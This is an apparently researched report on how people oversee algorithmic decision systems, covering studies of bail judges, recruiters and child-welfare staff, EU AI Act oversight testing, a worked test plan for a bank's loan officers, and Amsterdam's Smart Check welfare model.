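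Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness. Contacting more women did not seem to put candidates off, since the share who responded positively was very slightly higher for the more balanced lists. But Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, and an employer could have undone the recruiters' work at the interview.

### What operators know that the system does not

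Judges differ from one another much more than these recruiters do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies bail decisions in a large US mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The 2023 working-paper version covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of recommendations overall.

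Nobody can observe how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone, so Angelova and colleagues used the differences between judges to estimate how defendants at each level of risk would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse just for being lenient.

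In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random.

The researchers also measured racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm alone, so for most of them discretion did not make decisions fairer. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so the city would not have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

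The better judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the weaker judges, and in similar cases, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

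Years of experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, though this finding is tentative because there were 62 judges. A court would therefore have to identify the better judges from their records, which are informative because judges who did well in the first half of their cases usually did well in the second.

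In Allegheny County, child-welfare staff decide which calls about neglect to investigate, using a tool that scores each family from administrative records. Staff also hear what the caller is worried about, which the tool does not take into account. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) draws on four years of these decisions and interviews with the staff. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with staff deciding, and would have been 20 if the tool had decided alone. Staff explained that they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

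Operators also seem able to recognise some bad scores. In the study of Allegheny's staff that Green cites, staff were less likely to follow the tool when a software glitch had caused it to display the wrong score.

This may explain much of the contrast with the Joint Research Centre experiment. Its professionals saw the same six characteristics that the discriminatory AI used, and the only extra information they had compared with the fair AI was an applicant's gender and nationality. Their own preferences affected how they weighed these facts. In the courier's case, a loan officer who can phone and ask about the debt may make the decision fairer, but one who sees only the information the model used is more likely to introduce a personal preference than to correct a mistake.

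Extra information does not guarantee better decisions, however. The weaker judges also had it, but they gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state.

### Compared with what?

The Allegheny result looks less impressive when compared with the county's decisions before the tool arrived. Staff using the tool produced much smaller racial disparities than the tool would have produced alone, but about the same disparities as staff had produced without it. The 20-point gap is also hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone.

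These comparisons are useful in different situations. A government that plans to automate decisions needs to know whether adding a person makes the system fairer, while a bank that already employs loan officers needs to know whether adding the system makes their decisions fairer.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. The assessment uses age and criminal history, but not gender or race. Court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation when the case number ended in an even digit. Otherwise the judge decided without them.

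The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. Overall the scores changed almost nothing, and exactly 705 people in each group got a signature bond, which means that they went free on a written promise to return. The totals hide some movement, which the paper's counts make it possible to work out:

| Share released on a signature bond | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
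| Men | 74% | 72% |
| White arrestees | 77% | 75% |
| Non-white arrestees | 73% | 74% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 to about 12 percentage points, although the scores do not use gender. Imai and colleagues found signs that the judge became more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men rated as risky. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

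The researchers call these results suggestive, and only 400 of the cases involved women. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the trial's data, points out that the original analysis looked at a single judge. Judges varied a lot in the mid-Atlantic city, so one judge's decisions are a poor guide to how others would decide.

In a later analysis of the Dane County trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made those decisions worse. A 2024 version of the paper also found that the algorithm recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones.

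Set side by side, the studies disagree less than their headlines suggest:

| Setting | Person with AI, compared with the AI alone | Person with AI, compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and lending experiment, fair AI | Person adds a preference by nationality | Gender gap disappears, nationality gap stays |
| Hiring and lending experiment, discriminatory AI | No direct comparison | Worse for Italians, and for women when men decide |
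| Jobindex | Closer to gender parity | Slightly closer, but in different jobs |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Smaller racial gap for about a third of judges | Not tested |
| Dane County | Judge more accurate than the algorithm | Wider gender gap, little change by race |
| Allegheny County | Much smaller racial gap | About the same racial gap |

People made fairer decisions than the AI mainly when it was biased and they had information besides its output. There is much less evidence that people make fairer decisions with an AI than they did without one.

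### Time, incentives and uneven use

Time probably matters too. At Jobindex, the ratio rose with the attention candidates received. When recruiters used the AI's list, it was 0.734 for the candidates they saw on the screen, 0.783 for those whose details they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted. Fairness also varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters have less time for each job in busy periods. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that generally lasted under five minutes. But none of these studies randomly assigned operators different amounts of time, so the effect of time remains a reasonable guess.

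Incentives can change how the same operator responds to the same advice. Just before an election, for example, the bail judges followed recommendations to detain more often. Money made less difference than one might expect when the Joint Research Centre paid professionals according to how well their chosen applicants did. This gave most of them a good reason to follow either AI, but they mostly ignored this incentive. Unlike a bank's staff, however, they faced no penalty for discriminating.

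Groups can also end up with different outcomes when every operator treats them alike, if some operators follow the system more than others. A 2023 version of Albright's Kentucky study reports that recommending lenient bail widened the gap between how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received it. Judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations.

Overrides can produce a racial disparity even when no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose that judges in a rural county follow 90% of lenient recommendations and judges in a city follow 60%, whatever the defendant's race. Among defendants recommended for leniency, 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants appear before the rural judges. Then 84% of the white defendants in this group get lenient treatment (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%), but only 66% of the Black defendants do. Examining one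 judge at a time would not reveal the cause. A bank could have the same problem if staff at some branches trust the score more than staff at others.

### Which gap counts

Whether a result looks fair can depend on the fairness measure. The Jobindex ratio compares women and men among all available CVs, whatever their occupation. If employers advertise more jobs for electricians than for nurses, the ratio falls below 1 even when recruiters treat everyone alike, because most electricians are men.

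Comparing men and women within each occupation removes much of this problem, and the results look worse for women. Among people with CVs in the electrician category, women were 0.59 times as likely as men to be contacted. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, although nearly two-thirds of the CVs there were women's. In executive management, it was 1.39, in women's favour. Women had the advantage in 13 of the 87 occupational categories, even though the overall ratio for recruiters who consulted the AI was above the four-fifths mark.

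The Allegheny figures show the difference in selection rates, meaning how often the county investigated Black and white children. They don't show whether staff made the right choices. The smaller gap is an improvement if staff spared Black families pointless investigations, but the gap would also have shrunk if staff had left Black children in danger after the tool correctly flagged them. The study of mid-Atlantic judges comes closer to answering this kind of question because it compares people with the same potential for misconduct, but it has to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released.

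## Testing the operator and the system together

To test its loan officers and the scoring model together, a bank has to compare their joint decisions with those the model makes alone and those the officers make alone. Simpler tests leave out either the officers or the model.

Testing only the model leaves out the officers, who can raise or lower its accuracy. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare model tests to clinical trials, which test a drug under controlled conditions. Organisations also need something like the monitoring that follows a drug's release, because people use AI systems in ways that developers did not plan for. The paper sets out a testing programme and has no results yet, but the loan officers who altered input data to change an AI's decision are an example of such unplanned use.

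Checking that an override exists doesn't show whether operators use it well. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to ways of verifying them, and one of its checks for human oversight is that an operator can take control at any time. A tester at the bank could check this in a minute by approving one application against the recommendation. But all 48 physicians in the heart-sound trial could reject the AI's advice, and they still followed about 42% of it when it was always wrong.

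### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, compare checklists with empirical tests as ways of testing whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor using a checklist might ask whether someone has told the operator about over-reliance, whether the operator has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, operators would oversee the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the decisions they should have. Researchers could also compare different designs, such as several kinds of explanation.

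Checklists are cheap and familiar, but an organisation can pass one without having effective oversight. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete. Article 14 supplies the obvious items, but an auditor could add any number of others, such as the skills an operator needs or the longest anyone should oversee a system without a break. It is unclear how often to repeat the assessment, or whether evidence of a problem should trigger a new one.

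Experiments measure effectiveness directly, but they take time and require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from a hospital may not apply to a bank, and a new model or new staff may make earlier results obsolete. Langer and colleagues add that reliable conclusions often need several studies, so some requirements may have to be based on reviews that combine many experiments.

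Neither method can settle which definition of fairness is correct, and it is hard to set a pass mark for "understanding" a system's limitations. The right test also depends on the job. Someone overseeing self-driving vehicles has to stay alert for hours, while someone overseeing hiring may need training in ethical reasoning. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, small companies will not know whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass because its designers can justify it afterwards as the best possible.

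They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. This is sensible, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to use the checklist first to make sure the basics are in place, and then decide whether to run an experiment based on how much harm an uncaught error could do.

### The missing standard

European standards are supposed to make these requirements more concrete. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and the next in August. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025),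 last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

The German standards body DIN published the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes reaction times, overloaded operators, override functions and, most relevant here, "Testing for automation bias". That clause and the one on awareness of automation bias together take up less than a page, compared with about three pages for the part on remote biometric identification.

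*AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes the same draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and not specific to any sector. A provider could follow such a standard closely and still have little control over the caseload at a particular bank. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, offers guidance on human oversight. Its comment period closed in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025).

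The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain which systems count as high-risk but not how to test the oversight of those systems. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines that the Commission planned for 2026, including some on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. A test method would fit more naturally in those. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case the standards were not ready by 2027. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which gives practical recommendations to use until the standards arrive.

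A bank that wants to test its officers before December 2027 therefore has to design much of the test itself.

### A test plan for the bank

The plan below uses invented numbers. It assumes that an officer handles 40 applications a week.

1. Set the pass marks. The bank writes down what result would make it change or withdraw the system, before anyone sees the data. This prevents the kind of justification in hindsight that worries Langer and colleagues.
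2. Choose representative operators. The bank picks 24 officers at random from different branches, including new staff and people who dislike the system. Volunteers would probably be keener and more careful than average.
3. Keep the workload realistic. Officers get their usual ten minutes per case, with the usual interruptions and targets. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of an AI's output, so a test without targets could make oversight look better than it is. The test also has to last long enough for people to get tired or bored.
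4. Compare three arms. Each officer decides 80 applications with the score and 80 without it, and half of the officers start without it. The model also decides every application alone. Each file goes to one officer with the score and to a different officer without it, so all three arms cover the same 1,920 files and nobody sees a file twice.
5. Plant errors. In 96 of the files, testers add a mistake that leads the model to the wrong recommendation, such as a stranger's debt with a different date of birth in the credit report. Each officer sees four of them with the score.
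6. Repeat the test after six and twelve months, and after any major change to the model. The officers' results without the score show whether they are losing skill. A few branches that have not yet received the system should take the same test, so that the bank can separate its effects from other changes over time.

The arm without the score helps to explain a poor result. If officers correctly approve 80% of the planted files when they work alone but only 30% when they see a recommendation to decline, they can read the evidence but the advice is misleading them. If they approve only 30% either way, the problem is more likely to be the file, the screen or their training.

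Old applications are convenient for testing because a wrong decision harms nobody. But the bank knows the outcomes only of loans it approved, and even a good decision can end in default. For rejected applications, it could ask two senior lenders to judge the full documents without seeing the score, but any prejudice they share would then be treated as correct. The officers also cannot phone last year's applicants, so the test would miss errors that they normally catch by asking. A tester with a prepared set of facts could play the applicant on the phone.

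Schwartz and Waters treat long field studies across many sites as a separate layer of evidence, because some effects build up only over time. Their examples include employees losing critical skills and a tool shifting liability to frontline staff, neither of which would show up in a four-week test.

### How many errors are enough

The number of errors in the test determines how precisely the bank can estimate the share that officers catch. If $p$ is the true share and $E$ the margin of error, the number needed for 95% confidence is roughly

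$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

The required number of errors, $n$, is largest when $p=0.5$, where the result is most variable. For a margin of 10 percentage points, $n$ is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 errors. A margin of 5 points would require about 384.

Without planted errors, the bank would have to wait for the system to make 96 mistakes:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Cases needed for about 96 errors | Time for 24 officers |
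|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 1 week |
| 5% | 1,920 | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 9,600 | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 100 weeks |

The test would take ten weeks, and someone would also have to establish the right answer in all 9,600 cases to find the 96 errors. If the testers plant the errors, they know the right answers in advance.

The formula assumes that the 96 results are independent, and they are not, because a careful officer tends to catch several errors and a careless one tends to miss several. If each officer sees $m$ errors and the correlation between one officer's results is $\rho$, the test is only as informative as

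$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.1, 24 officers who see four errors each give the equivalent of about 74, and the margin grows to 11 points. Four officers who see 24 errors each give the equivalent of only 29, with a margin of 18 points. It is therefore better to test many officers briefly than a few at length. The errors should also differ from one another, since 96 copies of the same misplaced debt would mainly measure how easy that one is to spot.

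Comparing groups takes more planted errors. If half of them concern self-employed applicants and half salaried ones, the margin of error on the difference between the two catch rates is about 20 points, even if the results are independent. Reducing it to 10 points would take 192 planted errors in each group.

The share of right answers that officers overturn can be even harder to measure well enough. Officers who catch 30% of the errors of a system that is 99% accurate may overturn only about 0.3% of its right answers, under the break-even condition, before they do more harm than good. In a test with 1,800 right answers, the bank could be 95% confident of meeting that limit only if all the officers together overturned at most one. An ordinary test of a very accurate system can therefore easily show that oversight fails but will rarely prove that it improves accuracy. The limit is looser if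 a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary override.

### Why not plant more

An error in every second file would make officers more suspicious than usual, so the test would no longer measure how they normally work.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. A common version of this theory separates how well people tell errors from right answers and how much evidence they want before they act. It measures the ability with

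$$d' = z(c) - z(s)$$

where $c$ is the share of errors caught, $s$ is the share of right answers overturned, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve.

Officers who normally catch 30% of errors and overturn 5% of right answers have a $d'$ of about 1.12. In a test full of planted errors, they might become suspicious enough to catch 60%. If their ability has not changed, they will also overturn about 19% of right answers. The bank would report that oversight catches 60% of errors, although the officers are no better at telling errors from right answers. If they stayed this suspicious at work, with a system that is right 99% of the time, accuracy would be about 80%, compared with 94% at their normal level.

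The plan's 96 planted errors make up 5% of the files, which is still five times the natural rate for such a system. To measure the effect of this higher rate, the bank could plant errors in only 2% of the files for some officers. If those officers catch a smaller share of the errors, the share caught in ordinary work is probably lower still. Officers should know that the bank plants errors from time to time, but not how many or when.

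### What to measure

The main measures of operators' control over the system are the share of its errors they catch and the share of its right answers they overturn, and the bank should always report the two together. Their weakness is that testers decide how hard the errors are to spot. An unpaid debt under another surname is much easier to spot than an income figure with two digits swapped. Staff who want the system to pass might choose easy errors, so someone outside the lending department should select the errors from past complaints.

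To test accountability, the bank can check whether officers can explain their decisions later. Two weeks after the test, an officer gets the file back without the score and explains the decision to a reviewer, who compares the explanation with the documents. People can make up good reasons afterwards, but the bank can use the planted errors to check for this. Reviewers are measuring how well officers talk if they find the reasons for accepting a wrong recommendation as convincing as the reasons for rejecting one.

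For fairness, the bank compares final decisions by group in all three arms, because overrides can narrow or widen a gap. It can also count wrongful refusals among the planted files, which it normally cannot observe. But the samples are often too small to measure a gap precisely. In the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, the approval rates of 60% and 42% differ by 18 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Langer and colleagues ask whether a fairness monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of unfairness.

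To assess autonomy, evaluators can use a questionnaire to ask officers how much control they feel they have. The answers are useful because an officer who feels powerless may stop trying, but people can feel in control of decisions they hardly affect.

The bank can measure how much the system influences its loan officers by showing the same borderline file to different officers, some with a recommendation to approve and some with a recommendation to decline. If 70% of the first group approve the loan and 30% of the second group do, changing the recommendation shifted the approval rate by 40 percentage points, even if the officers say they decided independently. The bank should also count how many of the officers' overrides head office lets stand. A smaller shift is not always better, because an officer who ignored the system entirely would show no shift and might make worse decisions.

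### What a low override rate means

Many deployers will have no test results, only a log that shows how often operators override the system. Suppose that officers at three banks each override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%:

| | Good system | Passive officers | Fear of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's errors | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that officers noticed | 19 | 12 | 60 |
| Errors that officers corrected | 19 | 10 | 18 |
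| Right answers that officers overturned | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 100 | 84 |

The override rate is the same at all three banks, but for different reasons. At the first, the system makes few errors and officers catch nearly all of them. At the second, officers rarely check the system's output, and their few overrides do as much harm as good. At the third, officers are good at noticing errors but leave most of them uncorrected, perhaps because an override needs a written reason or because a manager will question it.

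An independent check of a random sample of recommendations would identify the first bank, because few of its recommendations would be wrong. The check would not tell the other two banks apart. Planted errors might not either, since a frightened officer and an inattentive one can both accept a wrong recommendation.

To tell them apart, the bank needs to know what officers thought before they decided. In a sample of cases, it could ask officers to record their views where managers cannot see them. The bank could then compare those views with the final decisions. At the third bank, many of the private views would be right in cases where the final decision was wrong. The method works only if officers trust that their views will stay private, and writing down a view may itself make them more attentive.

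Logs of what officers open can also help. If officers accept most recommendations without opening the credit report, they are probably passive. The time they spend in the file is weaker evidence, because an experienced officer may need only a minute, and a long visit may include time away from the desk.

The bank could also test this with an experiment. For two months, a randomly chosen half of the branches would stop requiring a written reason for overrides, and their managers would stop questioning individual overrides. If officers there begin to correct many more errors without overturning many more right answers, fear or paperwork was holding them back. If nothing changes, passivity becomes a more likely explanation, although officers who have seen colleagues get in trouble may need longer than two months to believe that the rules have changed.

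Evaluators can also track how the override rate changes when the system gets worse. If a faulty data feed doubles the number of wrong recommendations in March and officers still override 2%, they are not responding to the errors, whether or not they can see them. A trial in a separate test environment can hide fear of blame, because nobody gets into trouble for overriding a recommendation on a practice file. Some of the planted errors therefore have to appear in ordinary work, with a second person ready to stop any accepted errors before the applicant gets a letter.

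## Settling conflicts between the requirements

A test can show a bank that its officers' overrides make lending less equal, but not whether equality or the officers' discretion should give way. ALTAI has no rules for weighing one requirement against another either. The bank therefore needs a procedure, and should agree on it before anyone sees the results:

1. Separate legal minimums from goals that the bank may trade. The bank may not discriminate unlawfully, whatever it would gain. It may decide to spend twelve minutes on an application instead of ten.
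2. Look for a design that improves one goal without harming another. Showing the date of every debt on the officer's main screen would make overrides better informed and easier to explain, and would take no extra time per case.
3. Choose openly between the options that remain. Whoever chooses has to state what will get worse.
4. Record who chose, why, and which options they turned down.
5. Set a date for review, and name a result that would bring the review forward.

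The first step is difficult because the AI Act requires "effective" oversight without setting a numerical threshold, and the four-fifths rule is not EU law. A manager can also avoid an argument by calling a goal they favour a legal requirement, so the bank's lawyers should have to name the provision that imposes it.

### How 130 overrides change the result

In this invented example, a bank receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B.

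| | Group A | Group B | Ratio (B to A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Officers reject some of these | −30 | −50 | |
| Officers approve others against the system's advice | +40 | +10 | |
| Final approvals | 610 | 460 | 0.75 |

The officers overrode 130 of 2,000 recommendations, or 6.5%. A manager who looked only at that rate would see nothing unusual, yet the ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's has dropped below four-fifths. Officers rejected 5% of the group A applicants whom the system recommended approving, and 10% of those in group B. They approved 10% of the group A applicants whom the system recommended refusing, and 2% of those in group B.

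Both kinds of override lowered the ratio. The rejections alone would have brought it down to 0.79 and the rescues alone to 0.797, so the bank would miss the four-fifths mark even if it cancelled every rejection.

The bank should find out why this happened before it changes anything. Perhaps many group B applicants came through a broker who inflated their incomes, and the officers noticed. Or perhaps officers phoned group A applicants about a missing document but refused group B applicants without calling. Rereading all 130 files at ten minutes each would take about 22 hours.

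### Three ways to respond

Suppose the files show no good reason for the difference. The bank considers forbidding overrides, having a second officer review every rejection, or combining that review with shared criteria for overturning a rejection.

| | Forbid overrides | Review rejections | Review rejections and use common criteria for rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in A and B | 600 and 500 | 625 and 485 | 609 and 505 |
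| Ratio | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Overrides that remain | 0 | 90 | 94 |
| Officers' time | Saves up to 333 hours | Adds 13 hours | Adds 43 hours |
| Correct overrides lost | 65 | 10 | 18 |

The last two rows depend on further assumptions. Half of the original overrides of each kind were correct. A review takes ten minutes, and three-quarters of the rejections that reviewers drop were mistakes. Checking a refused file against the common criteria takes two minutes, and the criteria remove correct and mistaken rescues equally often.

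Forbidding overrides restores the system's own ratio and removes as many mistakes as correct decisions, so accuracy stays the same. But officers would no longer exercise judgment or have anything to explain, and only the head of lending and the provider could answer for a refusal. Nobody handling the courier's application could disregard a stranger's debt. A ban is also hard to reconcile with clause (d) of Article 14 in the European Commission's text, which requires that the people overseeing the system can override it. Refusals would also become solely automated decisions under the GDPR. The option therefore fails at the first step of the procedure.

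Reviewing rejections keeps more of the officers' judgment. The reviewer overturns half of the 80 rejections, 15 in group A and 25 in group B. Two people can explain each rejection that stands, which helps accountability. The bank also lends to the 40 applicants whose rejections the reviewer overturned, so it can see whether they repay. Officers lose autonomy unevenly, since they need a colleague's agreement to reject an application but not to approve one. Some may stop rejecting doubtful applications to avoid the extra step.

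Applying the same criteria to every refused applicant can even out the rescue rates. The bank might allow a rescue whenever an applicant has a signed contract covering the repayments, and require officers to check all 900 refused files for such a contract. In the example, officers then rescue 24 of 400 refused applicants in group A and 30 of 500 in group B, which is 6% of each. Group B gains 20 approvals, though on the same assumption only half of them would be correct.

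This brings the ratio back to 0.83, but some of the unequal treatment remains. Officers still reject 2.5% of the group A applicants whom the system would approve, and 5% of those in group B. Common criteria also limit officers to reasons that somebody thought of beforehand, so they may have to reject a good applicant whose circumstances the criteria don't cover. The bank could allow exceptions with a second signature.

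For a bank that can spare the time, the combined option is the best of the three. It adds about 13% to the 333 hours that officers already spend on 2,000 applications. The bank might record that the head of lending chose this option, accepted the loss of about 18 correct overrides, and will review it after six months, or sooner if the ratio falls below 0.75. The bank should also record that nobody has yet asked whether the system's own ratio of 0.83 is justified.

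### Thresholds, weighted scores and deliberation

The bank could instead have set a fixed threshold, such as a ratio of at least 0.8, and rejected any option below it. Everyone can check a threshold, and managers cannot relax it when a deadline approaches. But this rule would reject an option at 0.79 and allow one at 0.80, although chance alone can move the ratio by more than that. With 2,000 applicants, a process whose true ratio is 0.83 could easily produce a measured ratio anywhere from 0.77 to 0.90.

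People can also meet a threshold in ways that help nobody. Reviewing rejections gives 625 approvals in group A and 485 in group B, which is 15 fewer than group B needs for a ratio of 0.8. The bank could close the gap by finding 15 more creditworthy applicants in group B, but it could also do so by refusing 19 more people in group A.

Weighted scores let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. The bank gives each option marks out of ten, multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. In the invented marks below, the weights are for fairness, autonomy and speed, in that order.

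| | Fairness | Autonomy | Speed | Weights 50/30/20 | Weights 40/20/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid overrides | 9 | 0 | 10 | 6.5 | **7.6** |
| Review rejections | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Review and common criteria | 9 | 6 | 4 | **7.1** | 6.4 |

This method requires the bank to state how much speed it would give up for fairness, which managers otherwise leave vague. But a modest change in the weights gives the highest total score to forbidding overrides, even though that option scores zero for autonomy and probably breaks the law. The scores may also depend on who assigns them, as they did in the ALTAI assessments that Tokas and colleagues compared.

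In deliberation, the bank discusses the options with people they affect, such as loan officers and self-employed applicants. These people may know things that the figures leave out. The courier, for example, could point out that a signed contract is a poor criterion for people who work through delivery apps. Participants can also object to the choice of options, which a weighted score treats as fixed. But deliberation is slow, the people who attend may not be typical of those affected, and the bank can hear their views and still do what it had planned.

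These methods suit different parts of the procedure. Thresholds work well for numerical legal minimums and for triggering a review. Deliberation is better for choosing between lawful options, because that choice depends on whose losses matter more. Weighted scores are most useful as a check. If one option scores highest under every plausible set of weights, people don't need to agree on the weights.

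### Measuring groups that officers cannot see

The bank must know who belongs to group A and who to group B to calculate any of these ratios, but it may want to hide this from its officers so that they cannot act on it. It can do both by giving different people different data. Similarly, Jobindex hides names and gender from recruiters, while Kaya and Bogers measure fairness with self-reported and inferred gender. The bank could keep group membership in a separate file under a code. A small team would match it with the final decisions and send the head of lending only the totals. Officers could still guess from names and addresses, but the measurement would give them no further clues.

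The law is stricter when the groups are defined by ethnicity. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). Gender and age are not on the list, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them.

The AI Act's original exception for checking bias, Article 10(5), was narrower. It allowed providers to collect sensitive data to meet their duty to examine their datasets (Van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Article 4a has replaced it and extends the permission to deployers, such as the bank. The new article has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. For deployers it covers both high-risk and other AI systems, so the bank can use it before its scoring tool becomes high-risk in law.

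The processing has to be strictly necessary, and the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* adds these conditions:

- The bank must use strong security, such as replacing names with codes, and limit any reuse of the data.
- Only authorised people may see the data, and the bank must document their access.
- The bank may not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
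- Its records must explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

EU data-protection bodies had asked for such limits in a joint opinion of January 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary, they recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary and clearly defining its scope.

The scope of Article 4a is still uncertain in a case like the bank's, where the bias comes from the officers. For providers, the article refers to the duty to examine datasets for bias, but for deployers it refers only to "possible biases" that could lead to unlawful discrimination or similar harm, without specifying whether they must come from the system. The bank can therefore argue that the article covers the joint decision. Its argument is stronger if it retrains the model on officers' decisions, because the article gives particular weight to outputs that influence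 later inputs.

The ban on sharing makes independent checks harder, since the bank cannot send applicants' ethnic origin to an outside auditor. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a way around a similar obstacle. Data-protection law prevented the city from giving journalists individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

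A bank that deletes the data may have to collect it again if it wants to repeat the test after a year, though it can still keep the totals.

Some tools can search for bias without sensitive data on demographic groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes one and tests it on an algorithm that the Dutch education agency DUO used in checks on students. That algorithm had contributed to indirect discrimination. A tool like this can point to a group of people with unusual results, but somebody still has to work out who they are. If such tools become reliable, a bank will find it harder to show that it strictly needs sensitive data.

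### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced these choices with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of the real errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by journalists from three news organisations, describes the project using interviews, documents and the model itself.

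Smart Check flagged applications for investigation but did not decide on benefits. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. The city planned training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

The designers took fairness seriously. The model used 15 data points and left out gender, nationality and age. The city then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The first version turned out to be biased against people without Dutch nationality, although it had never seen their nationality. The figures from Lighthouse Reports also show how much depends on the choice of measure:

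| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was less fair to Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was defensible, but it made the disadvantage to non-Dutch applicants look smaller. By that measure, they were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people with nothing to investigate, they were 1.7 times as likely.

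The city then changed the weights in the training data. Applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less if their cases had deserved investigation, and for more if they had not. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that gap grew.

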